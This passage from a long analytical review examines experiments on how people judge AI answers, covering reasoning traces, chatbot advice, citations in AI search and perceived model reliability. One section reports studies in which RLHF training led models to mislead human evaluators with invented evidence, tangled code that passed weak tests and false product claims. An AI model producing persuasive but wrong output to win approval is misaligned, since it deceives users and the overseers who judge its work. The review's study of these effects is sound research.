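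There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the question. One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw R1's full reasoning trace (its intermediate steps), and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. The last two groups read explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. These were either one-sided, arguing that the answer was right, or two-sided, with arguments for and against it.

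| What participants saw | All answers accepted | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct (precision) | Judgements that were right (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 60.4% |
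| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% |

(Palod and colleagues report some of these figures twice, with differences of about a point.)

Half of the answers were wrong, so a participant who accepted everything would have an accuracy of 50%. With this even split, the accuracy of a yes-or-no judgement equals its AUC. The best two groups therefore had an AUC of about 0.60, almost the same as that of the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, who rated explanations by much older models.

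Those two groups reached 60.4% in different ways. Compared with people who saw only the answer, readers of the full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and the same share of the wrong ones. Readers of two-sided explanations accepted about 7 points more of the correct answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones.

Whether the trace or the two-sided explanation is better depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and each group accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 answers, the trace readers would accept about 80 more correct answers than the readers of two-sided explanations, and only three or four more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is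 plausible for a drug dose but not for most trivia.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that both increase misplaced trust compared with showing the answer alone. Their figures do not support this very well. Of the answers people accepted, 47.3% were wrong in the answer-only group, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other four groups. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only an answer had too little to judge it by. That seems right, but it implies that the explanations were of some use. One-sided explanations come closest to fitting the conclusion, since people who read them accepted more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones.

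The samples are too small to rank the explanations. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between accepting 54% and 47% of them is about seven judgements, and chance would often produce a difference that large. The same is true of the 6.6-point difference in accuracy between the best groups and the answer-only group. It is more certain that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, whatever they read.

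### Questions that people could work out

A person who can't solve an exam problem has to judge the answer by how it looks. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions that many people can solve if they stop to think. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

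Participants answered seven such questions, some with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification either way. In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had one. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

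Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often this happens. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give unaided, so some of those who "followed" it would have given it anyway. People may also have consulted the chatbot mostly on questions they found hard. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. However, it understates the effect on those who used the chatbot because it includes questions on which nobody consulted it.

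In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right.

| Experiment and condition | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
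| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

(All figures are for questions on which participants consulted the chatbot.)

Under time pressure, people showed no sign of telling correct advice from incorrect advice, although the difference from the untimed group was not statistically significant. Payment and feedback had a much clearer effect. With them, participants rejected 42.3% of incorrect advice instead of 20.0% and followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they became more selective rather than just less trusting of the chatbot.

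Participants who received payment and feedback probably followed less of the wrong advice because they worked on the problems themselves. On a question where the chatbot was unavailable, they were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment does not show which mattered more. Feedback may also have taught people that this particular chatbot was often wrong. Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong advice.

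People who rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot still answered incorrectly about a quarter of the time. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

Using the chatbot made people more confident whether or not it was right. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each question, confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

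### Giving up "I don't know"

Besides accepting a model's answer or giving their own, people can leave a question open, which is often sensible when the model's answer looks doubtful. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and let participants decline to answer. They chose details that are mostly missing from internet text, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

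Without the chatbot, and with no money at stake, participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With the chatbot, they declined between 1% and 6%. They answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5% without it, in pooled data from the experiments that measured correctness. It made little difference whether people had to request the chatbot's answer or saw it automatically, as they do with the summaries at the top of many search results.

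Participants in one of the experiments also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it. The first figure includes people who declined to answer, who presumably gave low ratings. But even if they had all given zero, the average among those who answered would have been only about 36.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who see a fluent answer need to feel less sure before they are willing to respond. A simpler explanation is that people needed to feel just as sure as before, and did so because they believed the chatbot. In one version of the experiment, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so it made sense to answer if you thought you were more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with the chatbot had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense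 given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the chatbot, and they lost about 6 cents per question on average. Participants without the chatbot lost about 1 cent per question, which suggests that they also guessed slightly too often.

Putting money at stake helped somewhat. Participants requested the chatbot's answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in one experiment), and their share of correct answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. In the last two experiments, the share of questions they declined rose from 1% or 2% to 7% or 8%, still far below the 39% to 41% among people who had no chatbot. Payment and feedback had a stronger effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. We should expect this difference, because paying people to be careful helps less when the question is about a film they barely remember than when it is a puzzle they can solve.

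These experiments cannot show how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, because the chatbot gave almost no right advice. They are also a poor guide to how often people encounter such errors now. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the chatbot is usually correct, though doing so would then mostly be reasonable.

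### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wrong answers may be hard to spot partly because post-training rewards models for responses that human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters miss an error, the wrong answer can score as high as a right one. An argument that hides the error will score higher than one that reveals it, so training could in principle make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

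*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using small models that are now several generations old. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

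Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers. On reading comprehension, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general chatbot ratings. On programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators' overall error rate on reading comprehension with the task-specific reward model rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

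The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic, but they passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. One faulty program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, approval of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

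Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the reading experiment's code and found a serious flaw. Training had cut the texts to about a tenth of their average length. In at least 86% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text. The language model therefore usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could improve only how the arguments sounded.

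Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and training no longer raised the model's rewards while lowering its accuracy. But they repeated only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. In the programming task, the cuts affected about a third of the problems, so that result may hold up better. Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that real raters often lack the time to read a whole text. They are right about raters, but this does not justify hiding most of the text from the model answering the questions.

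The 24-point increases on reading comprehension are therefore not a good estimate of what ordinary training does. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also supports the general concern. It trained small models to advise shoppers, with another language model playing the shopper and rating the advice. When the shopper rated the advice right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One trained model claimed that two televisions had a resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When the shopper rated the advice after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and real value both rose.

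*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that training on feedback raised satisfaction ratings but also increased weasel words and unsupported claims. Neither result shows how much more convincing the errors of today's commercial chatbots have become. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems. They dispute only how much we can learn about it from the 2024 experiment.

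### When people do catch errors

People who say they already know the answer are much better at judging whether the model is correct. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem with time, or could not solve it. In the answer-only group, participants who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 47% for everyone else. The 80% figure is rough because the group's overall accuracy of 53.8% implies that it is based on at most about a fifth of the group's judgements, but the difference is large.

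This is compatible with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people who rated their knowledge of a topic highly did no better than others, because someone can know a lot of physics without knowing the answer to a particular physics question. The participants who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before they saw the model's. This gave them something to compare the model's answer with, which may itself make errors easier to notice.

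Vaguer knowledge protects people less against wrong answers. In the film experiments, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers by two-thirds, so many people who would have been right on their own must have adopted a wrong answer instead. Their confidence without the chatbot was low, which suggests that many of their correct answers were close to guesses. People probably resist wrong advice when they are sure of their own answer, but none of these experiments tested this directly by measuring people's confidence in their own answer before they saw the model's. Confidence measured afterwards can't be used instead, because the advice raises it.

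People also differ in how readily they accept wrong advice. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to do so. Trust was a more consistent predictor than intelligence, which did not predict who followed the chatbot's advice in the second experiment.

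Visible contradictions also warn people that an answer may be wrong, though not every wrong answer contains one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reading model sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end before it was trained, and evaluators easily caught these errors. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which inconsistencies in a model's explanations made people less likely to rely on its wrong answers, which suggests that designers could use such inconsistencies.

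A general impression that an explanation makes sense is much less reliable. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. About 55% of the answers with helpful traces were correct, compared with about 44% of the rest, as calculated from the accuracy figures for the two groups. Some participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong, but acceptance still differed by 51 percentage points between the two groups, while accuracy differed by only about 11.

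## Do citations lead users to trust the right answers?

People who cannot judge an answer from its explanation may still be able to check it against a source, and many chatbots and search engines attach links to their answers so that users can do this. If links mostly accompanied correct answers, even a user who never opened a link could reasonably treat its presence as a sign of accuracy.

### Measuring citation support

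*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. *Citation recall* is the share of the answer's factual statements that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower. The first gives its opening year and cites two pages that both confirm it. The second gives its height and cites a page that doesn't mention the height. The third says how often workers repaint it and cites nothing. One sentence in three has full support, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%. All three sentences may still be true, because recall and precision measure only whether the cited pages support them.

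Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four generative search engines in early 2023. Human raters first scored how helpful and informative each answer seemed, then judged its citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
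|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The search engines with less precise citations seemed more useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the correlation is across only four engines, whose average usefulness ratings differ by at most 0.28 points. Because it compares engines, it does not show that people preferred the badly cited answers from any one engine.

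Copying probably explains much of the pattern. Bing Chat closely followed the wording of the pages it cited, so its citations were usually accurate even when the text was irrelevant to the question. For example, when the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Still, raters gave their highest scores to YouChat, which properly supported only about one statement in nine with citations, so missing citations did not make its answers seem less useful.

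### Citations in newer systems

Newer systems also cite pages that do not support their text. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news. Outside news, several recent audits have examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many search results.

The most favourable results come from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They searched for trending topics in March and April 2026, split about 7,500 Overviews into 98,020 individual facts, and had a language model compare each fact with the full text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the facts. Usually they did not mention the fact, but in about 4% of cases they contradicted the Overview or each other. The credibility of the cited websites had little to do with how well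 they supported the text. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of the output lacked full support.

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup with its own software for detecting unsupported claims, to test Google's AI overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded its model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The resulting article, which also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

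Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi's method was also strict, comparing each Overview only with the specific passages Google linked to, so a fact from elsewhere on the same page would count as unsupported.

In the most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Their automated classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. Human coders were more lenient, and after correcting for this the researchers estimate 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One AI Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

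| Audit | What it tested | Unit | Compared with | Units with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, early 2023 | All factual sentences | Pages cited in the sentence | 51.5% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, February 2026 | Individual claims | Linked passages only | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Single facts | Full text of all cited pages | 89.0% |
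| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | Statements with a citation | Pages cited for the statement | 56.7% |

The systems probably differ less than these figures do, because the questions varied and so did the amount of text judged as one unit. If each fact has an 89% chance of being supported and failures are independent, a sentence with three facts will be fully supported about 70% of the time. An Overview with 13 facts, about the average for Xu and colleagues, would be fully supported 22% of the time. Failures probably cluster in some Overviews, so the real share should be higher, but results for whole answers will still look worse than results for single facts.

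Xu and colleagues also counted a fact as supported if any page cited in the Overview confirmed it, so readers who open only the link beside a sentence may find less support than Xu and colleagues reported.

The health audit's results are worse if we also count statements without citations, as citation recall does. About 21% of all the statements in those Overviews were factual claims with no citation. If we add these to the cited statements that the researchers could check, recall is about 40%. This is lower than the average for the 2023 search engines, but it doesn't show that citations have got worse, because many of the health questions were long and complicated.

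### What links do to trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report the largest experiment on how links affect trust, for which they recruited 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read Google's generated answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score.

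Li and Aral showed one group answers presented as AI output without links. Another group saw the same text formatted as a traditional search result and was told that AI had not created it. People trusted the AI version less, but only by 0.04 points. When Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled the group labels, differences at least this large appeared 27% of the time, so the difference may well be due to chance. People were also less willing to share the AI version with a friend, by 0.14 points, and the evidence for this difference was stronger.

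Adding links to the AI answers raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. For some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment supports the claim that people did not react to one bad link when the others were intact, which is narrower than Li and Aral's conclusion that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

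The inflation question gives more direct evidence that links can make people trust a wrong answer more. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation recommended raising spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The article's title was enough to reveal the mistake, yet links significantly raised trust on this topic and only two others. This is a single question, and the effect might not recur with other errors.

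Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. But graduates trusted AI answers more overall, so their smaller response to links did not mean they were more sceptical. People who often used generative AI also trusted its answers more. Li and Aral say that people with little AI experience are among those links influence most, but their results show that the effect of links did not differ significantly with how often people used AI.

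Another group saw coloured highlighting instead of links. Green marked statements that the researchers had valid references for, and orange marked statements that they had found conflicting evidence for. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Li and Aral say it lowered trust whether the model's confidence was high or low, but nobody saw green highlighting alone. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If participants saw each version about half the time, answers with both colours earned about as much trust as answers with no highlighting, and the answers with only orange account for the fall. People therefore responded to a warning they could see, but not to a bad link they would have had to open.

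### One citation, five citations and random citations

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Answers were up to three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, which the researchers found by searching Google for the answer, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see its web address.

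Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not significant. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but the direction of the effect matches Li and Aral's finding.

According to Ding and colleagues, citations increased trust even when they were random. They do not report a direct test of this across all answers, but the design makes it likely. Participants did not inspect the citations for about 90% of the answers that had any. In those cases, random and relevant citations looked identical, so they should have had the same effect.

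The researchers also report that random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points compared with relevant ones. That drop seems too large to result from people spotting irrelevant citations. People inspected citations for only about a tenth of answers, so trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average that much. When people inspected random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Their trust in later answers did not fall either. Much of the 0.27 points may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups.

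Extra citations may matter more when people compare two answers than when they see only one, because they can see which answer has more. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan and colleagues studied people's votes between pairs of answers from models that search the web. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, including citations that did not support the claim. A vote for an answer doesn't prove that the voter believed it, but developers who train models on such votes would reward extra citations whether or not they support the text.

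### How often people check

People seem to trust answers with citations because the answers can be checked, but few people check. If enough users opened the links and abandoned systems whose links were bad, developers would have a strong reason to make citations accurate, and this trust would be sensible.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation in 9.8% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976). About 42% of those who saw citations did so at least once. These figures overstate how often participants checked the answers, because hovering reveals a web address, which can show that a citation is irrelevant but not that the page supports the answer. Some of the hovering may also have been accidental.

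Li and Aral did not count opened links separately, but participants who had links clicked 0.33 more times per page than those who did not. If all the extra clicks opened links, participants opened about one for every three answers. They also spent about six seconds longer on each page, which is not much time to read a source. The extra clicks and time were concentrated in the first few questions. Even on the first question, participants whose answer contained a bad link did not trust the answer significantly less.

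People in experiments may check answers more than usual because they know that researchers are studying their judgement. In ordinary use, people who get an AI Overview rarely check it against its sources, according to Pew Research Center research that Agnoli and colleagues cite. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, increased searches that ended without any click by 33%, and left users no more satisfied. People who get an Overview therefore also open fewer of the other pages that might contradict it.

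Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had inspected. They interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check when they already have doubts. The correlation fits this view, but participants chose which citations to inspect, so it cannot show whether doubt led to checking or the reverse. It could also arise if cautious people both check more and give lower ratings. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to check citations.

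Neither experiment measured whether people trusted correct answers more than incorrect ones. They show that citations raise trust overall. Whether this brings trust closer to accuracy depends on how much a citation reveals about whether an answer is correct.

### How much a citation should raise trust

We can work out how far a citation should change someone's confidence by comparing how often right and wrong answers have one:

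odds that a cited answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers with citations / share of wrong answers with citations)

If a system cites something for almost every answer, right or wrong, users can tell almost nothing about an answer's accuracy from the presence of a citation. This seems to be true of AI Overviews. Every Overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one citation. In the health audit, some had none, but they scored about the same against physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (40.4% of the available points, against 39.2% for Overviews with citations). Merely seeing a citation is therefore no reason to trust an Overview more, even though most Overviews with citations may be right.

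Users learn more by opening the link, but perhaps less than people expect. Suppose 90% of answers are right and links fully support 44% of the right ones, as Oumi found in February 2026. Suppose also that links fully support 20% of the wrong ones, which is only a guess. A user who finds full support should raise her confidence from 90% to 95%. If she doesn't find it, she should lower her confidence only to 86%, because 56% of the right answers also lack full support.

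Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was. Of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, 89% were for leaving things out and only 11% were for stating something wrong. Because the score mostly measures omissions, the finding doesn't show that unsupported statements are as likely to be true as supported ones.

How much checking helps also depends on the mistake. According to one Overview cited in the Miami Herald article, there was no record that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the Overview linked to a page that listed him as a member. Anyone who opened the link could have corrected the error. Another Overview in the article gave the wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley Museum. It linked to a Facebook page that did not give the date, a travel blog that was vague about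 it and a Wikipedia article that gave two different years, so a careful reader would have ended up unsure.

Checking a cited source can even seem to confirm a false answer. The journalist Thomas Germain published an invented story on his website about winning a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating and mentioned his victory. A reader who traced the claim to his website would have found full support for it.

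## Do users know which tasks and which models are reliable?

Checking every answer against its sources takes time, so it helps to know which chatbot to ask and which questions it usually gets right. People often try a model on a few questions and guess from the results how it will do on others.

### Predicting one answer from another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term *human generalization function* for how people change their belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing it answer another.

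In their survey, each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. They never learned which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems chosen to be difficult for language models. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements.

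For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change it, and showed participants more of those. Given both questions and whether the model had got the first one right, BERT predicted fairly well whether people would revise their estimate (an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the first answer was right). It predicted that people would revise their estimate after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

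People seem to reason about models much as they would about a person. If a model fails an easy question, they doubt it on hard ones, but they infer little from its success on an easy one. However, models' abilities aren't always correlated the way people's are. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics question but failed a short sum. It also solved a football puzzle about players swapping positions but failed another worded almost identically. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that those abilities are not.

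A more capable model could be worse in practice if users assume that a model that solves hard problems can also solve easier ones. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. If she sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, she may give it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

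Vafa and colleagues then tested whether real models have this problem. They scored eight models with

score = Σ [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / Σ [y + α(1 − y)]

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the confidence that people would have in it, and α is how much worse it is to use a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Someone with these priorities should use an answer only if her confidence is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a cut-off of 50% and α = 99 a cut-off of 99%.

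| Confidence needed to use an answer | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% cut-off and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them when mistakes have serious consequences.

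The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. At the 99% cut-off, nearly all of the score comes from wrong answers, and the division removes any credit for giving fewer of them. The scores imply that people would have about 63% confidence in the answers GPT-4 gets wrong and 61% in those that Alpaca, a much weaker model, gets wrong. If GPT-4 gave 20 wrong answers in 100 and Alpaca gave 60, people would expect about 13 of GPT-4's wrong answers to be right, compared with 37 of Alpaca's. The confidence figures came from BERT's predictions, and nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model. The results suggest that a stronger model's errors are slightly more surprising, but they don't suggest that people would be safer with Alpaca.

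### Questions that look easy

People's expectations about difficulty help predict which questions language models get wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked people how hard they found questions involving addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They then put the questions to 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both from 2023. The models made more errors on the questions that people expected to be harder.

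There was almost no level of difficulty at which users could safely assume the answer was right. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions.

The later models also abstained less. Early GPT-3 models often produced no usable answer, while GPT-4 almost always gave one, and many of the replies that replaced abstentions were wrong. The early models' "abstentions" were often nonsense rather than refusals to answer, so the change was not entirely a loss of caution. But users can recognize nonsense more easily than a plausible error. The models did not generally abstain more as questions got harder, so their answers to hard questions looked as definite as those to easy ones.

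In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. People could tell which questions were hard but still often marked wrong answers to them as correct. They checked answers reliably only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so the result may not apply to people working in their own field.

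These results are historical, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues also posted dozens of similar failures by models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a collection of failures cannot show how common they were.

The best current models fail simple questions only occasionally. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. For example, models had to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Those five passed 85.8% of families on average, where passing a family meant answering all four variants correctly on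 repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92.4%, according to Faisal's article (2026) on the technology site Paktechstan.

The errors cluster in certain families of questions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, only 78% of families would have no errors, even with just two tries at each of four variants. But the top models could also solve every family at least some of the time. So a user who sees a model answer a simple question correctly can't be sure it will get a slightly different version right, yet people in the survey by Vafa and colleagues made this kind of inference.

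Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A user who knew only this could avoid many of the failures by checking counts and positions in pictures herself.

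The benchmark probably makes simple questions look riskier than they are, because Kelly and colleagues based each family of questions on one that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which they themselves thought failure would seem absurd. Since they did not ask users how often they expected the models to be right, the results show where users could misplace their trust, but not whether they do.

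Reliability varies much more across all the models than among the top few. Kelly and colleagues chart 12 models, which passed between 18.6% and 92.4% of families. Yet when one success was enough, every model could solve at least 98.5% of families. Someone who remembers a chatbot's successes and forgets its failures could easily think that two very different models are equally reliable.

People also misjudge which tasks are worth giving to AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people expected AI to save them more than a minute per task, whether the task was easy or hard. It actually saved about 26 seconds on hard tasks and no measurable time on easy ones. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21% did. These experiments measured time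 and use rather than accuracy, but they suggest that people don't choose tasks mainly by how much the model can help.

### Do preference rankings reward accuracy?

People can consult a public ranking instead of testing models themselves. The best known is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a question, read answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, for a tie or for both being bad. They learn the models' names only after voting.

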